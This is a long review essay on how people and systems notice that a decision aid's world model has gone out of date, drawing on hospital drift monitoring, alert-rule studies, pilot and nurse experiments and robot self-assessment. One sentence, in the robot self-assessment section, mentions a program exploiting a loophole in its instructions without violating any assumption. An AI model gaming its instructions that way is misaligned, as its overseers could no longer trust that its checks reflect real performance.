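Reviews from 2026 suggest that hospitals often lack even an imperfect detector. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* reports that many institutions use AI without a sustainable way to monitor it, so a model may stay in use while it gets worse unnoticed. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* surveys proposed drift detectors but finds only a few recent reports of monitoring in operation. According to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, American and European regulators encourage monitoring without specifying how to detect drift, and many health systems lack the equipment or expertise.

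Tracking outcomes would reveal more than tracking inputs, but records of who actually had the disease may arrive late or never. Prevention can also make a correct alert look false, as in the factory example. If early antibiotics stop an infection from becoming sepsis, the patient's record will show no sepsis.

It is also hard to say how common serious drift is. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) cites a study that found deterioration in 91 per cent of 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields. The review warns against reading this as the proportion of pathology tools that will deteriorate, and calls drift a risk rather than a certainty. Participants in an interview study, *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025), commonly reported drift. But one described a model that worked for one group of patients and failed for others,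 which could happen on the first day of use, without any drift.

Michigan's experience suggests a simpler safeguard. Nurses noticed the excess of alerts and reported it, and a committee had the power to switch the model off. Finlayson and colleagues recommend making such reports easy and telling the people who make them what happened next. *High Time for Pathology AI* adds that departments should decide in advance what level of performance will trigger a warning or a suspension. However, complaints are much better at revealing excess alerts than missed ones, because a nurse will notice forty alerts in a shift but may have no way of knowing that the model failed to flag a patient it should have.

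### Public health data and the quiet day

Google Flu Trends, an older model whose users had no patient in front of them, estimated American flu levels from people's web searches. Finlayson and colleagues explain in their supplement that it relied too heavily on simple seasonal trends and made too little use of other public data. Its estimates steadily worsened and ended up far too high. Searches that rise every winter can match flu levels only while flu also comes every winter, and the model completely missed the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic, which did not follow the usual season.

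People who monitor public health data today have far more numbers to check. The Delphi Research Group at Carnegie Mellon University collects figures on cases, hospital stays and deaths from across the United States. Its reviewers look for outbreaks and errors among up to five million data points a day. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) explains why the group gave up on threshold alerts.

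The first version of the system issued an alert for any value too many standard deviations from its recent average. The average moved with the data, so this was already an adaptive threshold, but it produced tens of thousands of alerts a day. The reviewers looked at some, found little of interest and lost the motivation to continue. This is alert fatigue, in which people stop responding to alerts because so many have been useless. Combining alerts into batches hid important data, because nobody could tell in advance whether to group them by place, by disease or in some other way.

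The reviewers went back to inspecting graphs by hand, choosing where to look by intuition or by what they had heard on the news. They missed important events, especially in small regions. This way of choosing was also a relevance filter, but it suited neither the statisticians nor the people living in those regions.

More careful tuning did not solve the problem. Engineers adjust a threshold until its alerts match what reviewers expect, so the alerts increasingly catch the kinds of anomaly reviewers already know about and miss others. Joshi and colleagues call this the prescriptive alerting fallacy. The data also kept changing in volume and quality, so engineers would have had to constantly retune the thresholds for millions of data streams.

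Reviewers also couldn't interpret a day with few interesting alerts. Public health might have been calm, or the thresholds might have been poorly set. Reviewers can't tell which when an alert system reports only the values above its limit, because they can't see the values just below it.

The replacement system ranks data points by how far they depart from expectations, largest first, instead of applying an alert limit. Reviewers work down the list until the items are no longer worth their time. On a quiet day they can see that the top items are unremarkable, which is better evidence that nothing is wrong than an empty screen. This evidence is not conclusive, because if the expectations are wrong, a real outbreak may rank too low for reviewers to reach it. Joshi and colleagues say that users have to define these expectations, and that the team usually modifies the method about once a month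 as the data change.

In a three-month evaluation, reviewers using the new system recorded events 54 times as fast as with the manual tools they had adopted after abandoning alerts, and as many as 49 in one session instead of one or two. Joshi and colleagues present this as a gain over alerts, but it does not show how much better a ranking is than a well-designed alert. In a closer comparison, the full system was about five times as fast as a bare list of ranked graphs without the new interface.

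Only three people reviewed the data, and two of them belonged to the team that built the system. Speed is also an incomplete measure of success. The reviewers did not later correct their records, which is mildly encouraging, but Joshi and colleagues had no independent list of outbreaks, so they could not count the ones that everyone missed. The ranking plausibly made the work quicker and more bearable, but it is still uncertain whether it finds the unfamiliar events that tuned thresholds overlook.

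### Alert rules that outlive their purpose

Computer operations have the same problem on a larger scale. Engineers who run cloud systems, the networks of computers behind online services, write rules such as "alert if a processor is more than 40 per cent busy for five minutes". In *AlertGuardian*, Yu, Mai and colleagues (2026) examined more than 200,000 such rules at a large internet company and found that engineers often treated a rule as valid indefinitely once they had written it. As traffic and equipment changed, rules that had once made sense produced constant false alarms. The engineers were too busy with current incidents to repair the rules.

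More than 70 per cent of the company's systems each gave an average of at least 200 alerts a minute, or 288,000 a day. Some gave tens of thousands of alerts a day without any failure. One machine restarted every night on schedule, and each restart set off a burst of alerts.

AlertGuardian, the software that Yu and colleagues built, filters out noise by adding an imaginary alert that goes off every minute, whatever the system is doing. Real alerts that regularly appear alongside the imaginary one are probably unrelated to any failure, so the software hides them. This removed about 95 per cent of the alerts in each of the four systems tested. But the filter itself assumes that an alert which is always on is irrelevant, and a fault that develops slowly and then persists could trigger alerts that look much the same.

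A language model then proposes changes to the rules that produce the noisy alerts, and engineers decide whether to accept them. Their decisions, totaled across the four systems, were as follows.

| Proposed change | Proposals | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge duplicate rules | 194 | 158 | 81% |
| Combine rules for similar alerts | 385 | 111 | 29% |
| Change a threshold | 310 | 76 | 25% |
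| Add a condition about time | 285 | 30 | 11% |
| All | 1,174 | 375 | 32% |

The overall acceptance rate combines very different rates for different kinds of change. Merging two identical rules removes duplication, which would be sensible even if the environment had never changed. A new threshold or time condition updates an outdated rule to fit the present system, and engineers rejected most of those changes. Yu and colleagues suggest that time conditions are prone to error when workloads vary. We can't tell from the acceptance rates whether the engineers were right to refuse or were attached to their old rules.

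On one gaming platform, the average time to recover from a failure fell from 156 minutes to 21 after the company introduced AlertGuardian. Any part of the software could have contributed, including the summaries and suggested solutions it had started to write for each problem. Other changes at the company could also have contributed, since there was no similar platform without AlertGuardian for comparison.

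Yu and colleagues had only nine days of data from each system. They trained the noise filter on the first six days and tested it on the last three, so the test provides little evidence of whether the filter will go out of date over a year. The software checks a revised rule against past alerts to make sure it still catches the critical ones, but this check doesn't protect against failures that have yet to happen.

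### Alerts learned from past practice

Instead of writing rules, designers can have a program learn what people normally do and give an alert when someone does something else. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, tried this with the records of 4,486 heart surgery patients in Pittsburgh. Their program estimates P(*y* | *x*), the probability that doctors take action *y*, such as ordering a drug, for a patient in condition *x*. The anomaly score is

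1 − P(*y* | *x*)

If doctors gave a drug to 95 per cent of similar patients, leaving it out scores 0.95. The program scores the decision again a day later and uses the lower of the two scores, so a decision has to stay unusual to cause an alert.

Fifteen doctors, working in groups of three, judged 222 of these alerts. An alert counted as useful if at least two of the three doctors thought so. Overall, 55 per cent were useful, and the share rose from 25 per cent of the alerts with the lowest scores to 66 per cent of those with the highest. In one good example, a patient stayed in hospital longer than planned and nobody renewed an order for thyroid medicine.

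This is a promising result for a program that needed no hand-written medical rules, but it does not show how well the alerts would work on a ward. Hauskrecht and colleagues deliberately chose more of the stronger alerts, and the doctors reviewed them in old records, without other work competing for their attention. The doctors also disagreed often. In one group, two of them gave the same answer on only 59 per cent of alerts.

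In one alert, the program wrongly recommended heparin, a blood thinner that patients usually receive after heart surgery, for a patient who had gone back into surgery because of persistent bleeding. A note in the file explained this, but the program did not read notes.

A more basic limitation is that the program treats usual practice as correct. It learned from patients treated between 2002 and 2004. If a new trial then showed that the drug in the 95 per cent example was harmful, the first doctor to stop prescribing it would receive an alert with a score of 0.95, while a colleague who kept prescribing it would get a score of 0.05 and no alert. Hauskrecht and colleagues note that the program can keep learning from new cases, which would correct this once enough doctors had changed their prescribing. Until then, its alerts would put pressure on the doctors who changed first.

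## Controlled experiments: whether people notice and correct a bad recommendation

Counts of hospital alerts can't show what the same staff would have decided without the software. Experimenters can find out by giving similar people the same problem with different kinds of help. They can also include bad advice on purpose and see who follows it.

### Pilots and a forecast treated as fact

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested 30 airline pilots with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The pilots had to decide how an aircraft already in the air should avoid bad weather. They could see maps of the current weather and a one-hour forecast. Layton and colleagues randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of a planning aid:

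- In the sketching version, pilots drew a route by clicking on navigation points, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes.
- In the on-request version, pilots could also set limits on turbulence and rain, and ask for the shortest route within those limits.
- In the automatic version, pilots had the same tools, but the computer also proposed a route at the start that avoided all forecast turbulence and rain.

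The program's world model did not represent uncertainty, so it treated the forecast as fact. For a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, it therefore proposed a poor route, which went east between two severe thunderstorms that might grow and merge, and passed very close to the forecast position of an intense storm. A route to the west was better, and the pilots could have worked this out because they had the weather maps and knew that forecasts can be wrong.

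The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group made each choice.

| Flight and choice | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to the Chicago area: took the computer's reasonable route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Oakland to Joliet: took the less efficient southern route | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio: took the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the same experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues write that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The counts were four pilots and one. Layton and colleagues report a chi-square test for the first two flights but not for the third. Applying the test to the bottom row gives a p-value of about 0.30, so if the design had no effect, differences at least this large would appear in about three experiments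 out of ten.

The top row is much stronger evidence that the design affected the pilots' choices, with a p-value below 0.004. But the computer's route on that flight was sensible, so the pilots who accepted it made no mistake. Most of the sketching group chose a more cautious route, farther from the storm.

The Oakland flight shows that pilots without computer-generated routes can overlook differences in flight time and fuel use. Headwinds made the southern routes about eight minutes longer and increased fuel use by about 3 per cent, but three pilots in the sketching group didn't realise this because they never opened the wind map. On the San Antonio flight, one pilot in that group went all the way round the eastern side of the storms and used 24 per cent more fuel than the western route needed. On a fourth flight, which had fewer sensible routes, the three groups made similar choices.

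### How early advice changed the pilots' search

On the Portland flight, six of the ten pilots in the sketching group worked out more than one route in detail, compared with one pilot in each of the other groups. The sketchers also looked at the weather more closely, because they had to build their routes one leg at a time. At one navigation point, they zoomed in to choose between turning towards the destination and staying farther north. They saw how close the turn would take them to the storm, and so considered that the forecast might be wrong. Most of the other pilots looked at the computer's finished route on a national map, where it seemed fine.

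On the San Antonio flight, nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group explored more than one general direction in detail, compared with five in the sketching group and three in the on-request group. Some of those nine still chose the poor route, so choosing it doesn't necessarily mean that pilots stop thinking once a computer gives them an answer.

Several pilots in the automatic group noted the computer's eastern route and then produced a western one for comparison. They rejected the western route because the turbulence display showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes on its last third. They saw no other plausible alternative and returned to the computer's suggestion, with no sign that they had considered how uncertain the weather around it was. They chose it because they had come to treat it as the default and examined the western route more critically.

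One pilot in this group said afterwards that he preferred the western route to the one he had chosen. So did the pilot in the sketching group who had chosen the eastern route without a suggestion from the computer. That pilot had picked each leg to avoid the nearest storm, one leg at a time, and never compared the two directions as a whole.

Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" a shallow explanation. Telling pilots to check the computer's advice would probably have done little for those who believed they already had. The researchers overlooked something too. They had designed the San Antonio flight to test whether pilots would consider uncertainty, but didn't foresee that the same issue would affect choices on the Portland flight.

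### Model blindness

The pilots could see the weather that the program had misjudged. Other aids also control what their users see. In *Model blindness*, Parmar, Illingworth and Thomas (2021) argue that an aid built on a model can make decisions worse by filtering out relevant information and presenting irrelevant information. They distinguish limits on performance that come from the model, the user's strategy and the context, and use simulations to show how model blindness could affect performance. These simulations show what would happen if people behaved as the researchers assume, and experiments are needed to test that assumption.

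Feedback can make up for a variable missing from a decision aid if people see the results of their choices and are free to try something else. In an invented example, a delivery company's aid recommends the shortest road to a depot, so it always chooses road A, at 20 kilometres, over road B, at 26. Roadworks then increase the journey on A to 50 minutes, while B takes 35. The screen shows only distances, so the driver has no reason to reject A before setting out. After a few late arrivals, the driver may try B and find it faster, even without learning about the roadworks.

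Two route-recommendation experiments in 2023 tested whether such misspecified aids harm performance. They found little evidence of the predicted harm, because participants learned the model's limits from feedback and explanations. This is evidence that users can notice a model's faults when feedback is informative. At the cracked reservoir, the operator also got feedback when the second pump started and the warning cleared, but it seemed to confirm the wrong diagnosis.

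### Nurses and misleading predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and Woods ran a much larger experiment, which they describe in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and judged whether the patient was heading for an emergency.

Participants saw the AI's prediction of an emergency as a percentage, notes marking the data relevant to the patient's condition, both, or neither. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) adds that vital signs and laboratory results were always visible. Participants rated their concern from 0 to 10, and did well if they gave high ratings to emergency patients and low ratings to the others.

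Participants performed 53 to 67 per cent better than they did without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when the predictions were most misleading. Performance can fall by more than 100 per cent because it is measured by how much more concerned participants are about emergency patients than about other patients. If they rate emergency patients 4 points higher on average without AI, a fall of 100 per cent removes that gap. A fall of 120 per cent reverses it, so they are 0.8 points more concerned about the patients who are not in danger.

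The algorithm struggled with some cases that participants found easy on their own, and its misleading predictions on those cases led participants to misjudge them too. Follow-up analyses suggested that participants could not reliably tell a good prediction from a bad one. Morey, Rayo and Woods think the predictions changed how participants assessed the patients, and don't attribute the misjudgments to laziness or to a conscious decision to let the AI decide.

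Adding explanatory notes to a prediction made no significant difference. Ohio State University reports that performance collapsed even when the explanatory data did not support the prediction. Notes shown without a prediction had a similar but weaker effect. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo says "swept everything else away", so notes might work better beside a less prominent prediction. The notes also marked facts about one patient, so a nurse may learn very little from them about where the model tends to fail.

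In his December 2025 slides, Woods summarises a study in which AI had helpful and harmful effects as problem difficulty varied, and explanations did not improve joint performance. He doesn't name the study on the slide, but it is almost certainly this one, since he is a co-author and the findings match. TDAI's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) dates the journal article to 18 June 2025.

An average can hide this pattern. Suppose that every good prediction improves performance by 60 per cent and every bad one reduces it by 108 per cent, the middle of each range. An aid with good predictions in 90 per cent of cases raises average performance by 43 per cent. If the patients change and only half of its predictions are good, it lowers average performance by 24 per cent. It breaks even when about 64 per cent of its predictions are good. A hospital that had measured only the original average would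 not know how far performance could fall.

The experiment gives better evidence of how people respond to bad predictions than of how often they will encounter them, because the researchers deliberately tested a range of AI performance. In addition, most participants were undergraduates reviewing past cases, and the twelve licensed nurses were too few to show whether experience on a ward would have protected the other participants from being misled.

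### Noticing that the aid has changed

A person who can't tell whether a recommendation is wrong might still notice that the aid has started to behave differently. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, tested this with 252 people recruited online. Participants were shown portraits from the American Civil War and looked for other photographs of the same people, using a face-recognition program that returned a ranked list of possible matches. Each participant did eight searches, and each search used either a 2017 model or a 2021 model, chosen at random. Participants weren't told which. After every search but the first, they judged whether the model was similar to the previous one or different.

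Participants were right 49 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. They said the model was different 57 per cent of the time when it had changed and 62 per cent of the time when it had not. These figures suggest a general tendency to answer "different", without any real ability to detect a change. Mohanty and colleagues instead conclude that participants were better at identifying changes than at noticing when the model had stayed the same.

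The task was hard because the portrait usually changed as well, so different results might reflect a new face or a new model. The number of results could have helped participants tell the models apart, since in a small benchmark the old model returned about 378 results per search on average and the new one about 20. The comparison screen showed this number for both searches, but differences in it did not significantly predict participants' answers. They relied on their own impressions of how accurate each search had been.

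On average, participants rated the new model as more accurate than the old one, at 34 versus 18 on a scale from −100 to 100. But they couldn't reliably tell whether the model had changed between two particular searches.

The change of model still affected participants' work. With the new model, they spent about 17 seconds less on each search, and the odds that they would declare a match were 46 per cent higher. They found 63 per cent of the correct matches in their results, compared with 56 per cent with the old model. The accuracy of the matches they declared hardly changed. Believing that the model had changed made little difference to their behaviour, except that they scrolled through about two more results.

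The experiment doesn't directly test whether people can detect an outdated world model, because an update changes the software, whereas a world model can become invalid when something outside the software changes. It does show that an aid can change what people decide without their noticing that the aid is different. A user with years of practice might notice more than someone who has done eight searches.

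### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias can lead people to act on wrong advice or to miss a problem because the automation didn't flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of both errors in aviation and monitoring tasks.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured how often 1,592 members of the American public and a group of cadets at West Point, the United States Military Academy, followed wrong advice from an AI decision aid. The public did so in 9.0 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. Both groups more often rejected correct advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. The cadets' training may explain why they followed wrong advice less often, but so may their age or the academy's selection process.

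People who become more suspicious of an aid may therefore lose some of its benefits. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a simulation study in which an AI sometimes gave unsafe recommendations, discusses this as the "mysterious oracle dilemma". An AI that improves on current medical practice must sometimes recommend treatment doctors would not have chosen. If it doesn't explain why, a doctor may not know whether the advice is dangerous or better than normal treatment.

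According to the same study, critics could dispute which recommendations were unsafe, because nobody knows the one correct treatment for sepsis. An independent panel of specialists reviewed the study's scenarios to reduce this problem. The nurse experiment avoided the problem by using past cases, in which the researchers knew which patients had needed emergency care.

### Why the experiments disagree

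The pilots and nurses sometimes followed bad advice, while the participants in the route-recommendation experiments mostly coped with it. The most plausible explanation for the difference is feedback. People who chose routes could learn from the results, but the pilots planned four flights without flying any, so they never found out whether the storms merged. This is an inference, because the experiments also used different people, tasks and aids. A direct test would give the same faulty aid to two randomly assigned groups and show only one group the results of its decisions.

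Access to the omitted data explains the difference less easily. The pilots had the weather maps and the nurses had the patients' vital signs, yet bad advice still influenced them, so access alone is not enough, though it is sometimes necessary, as it was at the reservoir. These experiments can't show how much access helps, because none compared an aid that displayed the omitted data with an otherwise identical aid that hid it.

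Researchers have compared people with different levels of expertise, though not by random assignment. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. The four without it all used experts on tasks that suited their work. Five of the nine with it used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The survey suggests that many of these workers had little reason to check the advice carefully.

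Expertise may help for a different reason. *What's the Difference?* (2026) cites a study of clinical decision support in which non-specialists were especially likely to accept incorrect recommendations. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a theory that people with little experience of a task rely more on automation, and cites research suggesting that reliance depends on whether they trust the automation more than themselves. But the pilots in the flight-planning experiment were all experts doing a realistic task, and those with more flying experience did no better than the others. Expertise probably protects people best when it leads them to examine the part of the problem that the aid got wrong.

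The evidence on time pressure is mixed. According to *Stuck on Suggestions*, its effect on automation bias may depend on the task. *What's the Difference?* describes an experiment in which pathologists estimated the proportion of tumour in tissue samples. When the AI's estimate matched a pathologist's own mistake, it reinforced the mistake, and time pressure unexpectedly weakened this effect. This result concerns advice that agrees with an existing error, so it doesn't show whether a hurried nurse is more likely to accept a bad prediction that contradicts her own judgement.

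The effort needed to correct an aid may matter too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra work. People with more favourable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer mistakes. Effort may have affected the flight-planning experiment as well. Two pilots in the sketching group made six attempts at a route before settling on one, while accepting the computer's route took much less work. But Layton and colleagues did not vary effort separately from the design of the aid, so the role of effort there is also an inference.

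Long use is harder to study in an experiment. The pilots' experiment took about three hours, half of it training, whereas a hospital may use the same software for years before its patients change. In a thesis based on simple tasks with lay users, Zhang found that people were particularly likely to rely too much on AI when decisions were difficult and after they had used the AI repeatedly. If the same is true of experts at work, they could find it hardest to question an aid with a long record of good advice when its world model becomes invalid. To test this, researchers would have to let people use a reliable aid long enough to trust it, then change the environment without telling them.

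## Engineering tests: systems that check their own assumptions, adapt or hand over

Users may not notice that an aid's world model is out of date, so engineers have tried to build systems that do some of the checking. Such a system can monitor the assumptions it depends on, relearn what is normal, or pass the decision to a person or a simpler controller. All of these methods rely on something staying fixed, and tests of them are more informative when the designers did not choose which changes the system would face.

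### Checking a list of assumptions

Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, tested a way for robots to estimate whether they will finish a task in time. In one test, a simulated robot had to drive through a maze to its charger. One program made a map from an overhead camera, another planned a path and a third controlled the wheels. The method works as follows:

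1. The designers list what each program relies on. For example, the mapping program needs the robot to be the only blue object in view, and the wheel controller needs wheels that drive straight.
2. For each assumption, they write a small program called an alignment checker, which scores how well recent observations satisfy it.
3. They add progress checkers, such as the robot's average speed and the share of the distance it has covered.
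4. During a run, the system looks for the most similar scores in past runs and sees how much longer than planned the robot took from there.

The estimate is

predicted time = time so far + planned time remaining × delay factor

Suppose the robot has been driving for 20 seconds, the plan allows 30 more, and the limit is 60. In the five most similar past cases, the delay factors were 1, 1.2, 2, 2.5 and 3, so the predicted total times are 50, 56, 80, 95 and 110 seconds. Two of the five are within the limit, so if all five cases are equally similar, the estimated chance of success is 40 per cent.

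Progress checkers exist because designers will miss some assumptions. By tracking the robot's average speed, a checker can detect a slowdown even if nobody listed its cause. A similar check could have helped at the cracked reservoir. Two healthy pumps should raise the level by 84 centimetres in three hours, but with the leak they need three and a half hours. The delay would have shown that starting the second pump had not solved the problem, though it would not have identified the crack.

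In each of four mazes, runs with more violated assumptions took longer, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. The method also gave failing runs a much lower chance of success from early on, both in the mazes and in two other case studies. But the researchers disturbed the maze robot in only four ways (camera noise, camera distortion, a changed wheel speed and a pull to one side), and they had written a checker for each. They did not disturb the camera's position, which had no checker. The maze results therefore show that the method can predict the effects of problems its designers expected.

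Another case study comes closer to an invalid world model. A simulated robot planned its moves for an assumed world that differed from its actual one, for instance in the position of the walls or the chance that a move would succeed. Cao and colleagues trained the predictor on worlds with at most one difference and tested it on worlds with two, so the test used new combinations of familiar kinds of difference.

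The least familiar disturbance involved a real robot arm that had to arrange blocks on a table. For the first minute, the researchers moved each block the arm reached for before the arm could grasp it, which had never happened in the training runs. They conclude that the method can give accurate estimates when conditions change suddenly, but they tried only six such scenarios across the three case studies.

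*Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023) adds an estimate of whether the first prediction is correct. This estimate depends partly on how far the present scores are from those of the most similar past cases. It should help when a new problem produces unfamiliar scores, but much less when the scores look familiar, as they would at the cracked reservoir.

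*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) objects that designers can rarely list and validate every assumption, and that the checks could take more resources to run than the program they protect. A program can also exploit a loophole in its instructions without violating any assumption. The paper proposes that the robot also assess itself, using its own model of the decision. A robot in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022) did something similar by simulating each task 100 times and reporting its confidence on a scale from "very bad" to "very good". Such simulations account for the uncertainty represented in the model, but they repeat its false assumptions. For example, if the reservoir aid's model leaves out leaks, it could simulate its pump 100 times and never find one.

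### Alerts that depend on the plan

A system that runs many checks can produce a lot of alerts. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (Wilkins, Lee and Berry, 2011) describes software from the early 2000s that tried to avoid this. It helped army commanders follow hundreds of soldiers, vehicles and robots by comparing incoming reports with the current plan. By default, a unit counted as late after 30 seconds and out of position after 150 metres.

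The software estimated the value of information, which is how much a report could help the commander make a decision, and the value of an alert, which also takes into account the disruption it would cause. A valuable report might still not justify an alert if the commander had something more urgent to do. A report of something the commander already knew had no value. For example, after warning that two friendly units might fire on each other, the software held back similar warnings about the same unit for two minutes. After 12 minutes, it no longer assumed that the commander remembered an alert.

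The plan gave the software some of the context that fixed priorities lack. In one simulated battle, enemy vehicles reached a point where the battalion's plan called for a decision about an attack. The software alerted the battalion commander but not a company commander, because the company's plan contained no such decision. It alerted both commanders when one of the company's platoons strayed towards another unit.

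During the most detailed 90 minutes of the simulation, the battalion's software received more than 45,000 events and issued 73 alerts, or about one every 74 seconds. Wilkins and colleagues, together with their military experts, judged that more than 90 per cent of the alerts were worth issuing and that the software had missed nothing important. The reduction is impressive, but the developers helped to judge their own system and had filled its knowledge base with the test scenarios in mind.

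The software could also judge importance only by what its designers had modelled, mostly time and location, so it could not warn that a mission might fail because too many soldiers had been hurt. Commanders could partly make up for such gaps by asking for certain reports whether or not the plan needed them, as when someone tells a robot to report any fire it sees. However, someone still had to think of each kind of event in advance.

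### Suspending alarms while the system relearns

When conditions have changed for good, an aid that keeps comparing them with the old ones will give false alarms indefinitely. Witulska, Barszcz and colleagues (2026) propose the following sequence for machines that produce continuous data:

1. A separate detector watches for a change in operating conditions.
2. When it finds one, the system stops making decisions about anomalies.
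3. The system retrains on data from the new normal conditions.
4. It starts giving alarms again.

If operators record changes to the process, they can also schedule retraining in advance. Witulska and colleagues did not test this, and they leave retraining triggered by such changes to future work.

They did test PeriodicCALM, a detector for cyclostationary signals, whose statistical properties repeat in a regular cycle. A gas compressor, for example, produces a jolt of vibration at the same point in every cycle, and a simpler detector may report each jolt as an anomaly. PeriodicCALM learns a normal range for each point in the cycle. It flags only readings that are both improbable overall and outside the range for that point.

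In the simulation where the older detector did worst, 9.4 per cent of its alarms were correct, compared with 97.4 per cent for PeriodicCALM. On nine one-second recordings from a real compressor, PeriodicCALM rejected about 65 per cent of the anomalies the older detector had reported. The researchers judged these results by eye. The recordings contained real disturbances, possibly from electrical interference, but the machine's normal cycle stayed the same.

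This kind of detector could account for the farm that draws water from the reservoir every summer. It would treat a loss of 20 cubic metres an hour as normal in July but still report the same loss in October. However, users must know the length of the cycle, and Witulska and colleagues recommend at least three full cycles of training data. Collecting that much data takes about a seventh of a second for the compressor and three years for the farm.

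The proposed sequence has a risk that PeriodicCALM's tests did not cover. The system gives no alarms while it is suspended, and somebody has to confirm that the new conditions are normal. If the reservoir aid had suspended its alarms when the floor cracked and retrained on the following week's data, it would have classified the leak as normal.

### Wear or a new normal

Wind-farm operators can train a model to predict a turbine's power from the wind speed, turbulence and air temperature, and treat an unexplained shortfall as a possible fault. *Labelling Drifts in a Fault Detection System for Wind Turbine Maintenance* (Martinez, Viles and Cabrejas, 2021) points out that a shortfall can also appear after someone recalibrates a sensor or replaces a part, in which case the model needs an update. If the cause is wear, the operators should leave the model unchanged, because they want it to reveal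 wear.

A recalibrated wind sensor and worn blades can produce the same gap between predicted and measured power. Below its maximum output, a turbine's power grows with roughly the cube of the wind speed. If the recalibrated sensor reads 1 per cent too high, the model predicts about 3 per cent too much power, and a healthy turbine appears to be underperforming. Blades worn enough to lose 3 per cent of the power would leave the same gap. Retraining the model would remove the gap in either case, which would hide any wear.

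Martinez and colleagues therefore reject continuous retraining for fault detection and prefer to look for a change first, then decide whether to retrain. To test how well existing detectors locate changes, they asked four experts to mark periods of changed behaviour in three years of data from 98 turbines, and compared the output of ten detectors with these labels. Four of the ten show the range of results.

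| Detector | Alarms that matched a labelled change | Labelled changes detected |
|---|---|---|
| GMA | 57% | 32% |
| SeqDrift2 | 52% | 74% |
| CUSUM (cumulative sum) | 41% | 82% |
| STEPD | 26% | 82% |

The changes in this test came from turbines in service, so the detectors' designers had not chosen them. That makes the modest results more informative than a high score on artificial faults. The results are still rough, because the experts identified changes by looking at graphs and the detectors used settings from an earlier article that were not tuned for turbines. Every detection rate is a multiple of 1/38, which suggests that the experts labelled only 38 changes.

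Even a perfect change detector would not tell wear from a new normal, so operators need evidence from outside the signal. Martinez and colleagues plan to add maintenance orders to the experts' labels. If a shortfall begins on the day a technician recalibrated the wind sensor, operators probably need a new model. If there is no such record, it is safer to keep the old model and inspect the blades.

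Another option is to keep the definition of normal fixed. In *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026) used cameras to monitor a small crane. Their system estimates properties such as the strength of each motor from the crane's recent movements, and predicts the crane's next position. It gives an alarm if the estimates or the prediction errors are too far from those in a set of normal runs. The system adapts only in that it estimates the crane's current properties. Its reference runs don't change, so it will not gradually accept wear as normal.

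The researchers recorded 80 normal runs, 40 in which something hit the load or its cable, and 120 in which they slowed a motor to 75, 50, 25 or 0 per cent of its normal speed. With noisy camera data, the system scored 26 per cent higher than the best alternative on a standard measure of detection. With precise motion tracking, the gain was only 3 per cent. When a motor ran at 75 or 50 per cent of its normal speed, the system correctly identified which motor it was in 88 per cent of cases using the noisy data.

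The researchers physically disturbed a real crane, and the system had not trained on collisions. But they chose all the faults, held each motor at one speed instead of wearing it down gradually, and excluded runs in which a camera lost sight of the load. Because the reference is fixed, if the owners fitted a faster motor, the system would probably treat it as a fault until somebody recorded new reference runs. It would at least identify the motor, so the owners would know which maintenance record to check.

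A system could keep both kinds of reference. For a slowly leaking reservoir, the display would show the relearned output of 80 beside the original 100. The difference would alert the operator to the change without raising a new alarm every day.

However, no choice of baseline would have added the missing leak to the reservoir aid's equation, because that requires the system to change the structure of its model. *Experience-based Refinement of Task Planning Knowledge in Autonomous Robots* (2025) describes a planner that refines its knowledge from experience and can reveal relationships its model lacked. On a real NAO robot, it failed to predict problems mainly because distance measurements were inaccurate, so a system that learns from its own failures needs sensors good enough to show what was different about them.

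### Learning when to defer to a person

Some systems hand over decisions they are likely to get wrong. The simplest rule is to defer to a person whenever the model's confidence is low. This gives little protection against an invalid model, because its confidence may be high even when it is wrong. The sensor aid, for example, reported 99.6 per cent confidence in a fault that didn't exist.

A method called learning to defer also considers how well the person is likely to do. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, explain that the original version trains two models together, one to make decisions and one to choose who decides. With *s* equal to 0 when the model decides and 1 when the person does, training minimises the total of

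(1 − *s*) × model's loss + *s* × (person's error + cost of asking)

The system learns to divide the work according to how well the model and the person did in the training data. In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 online purchases are routine and 200 are difficult. The model classifies 95 per cent of the routine purchases and 70 per cent of the difficult ones correctly. A fraud analyst classifies 85 per cent of the routine purchases and 90 per cent of the difficult ones correctly. The system therefore learns to send only the difficult purchases to the analyst.

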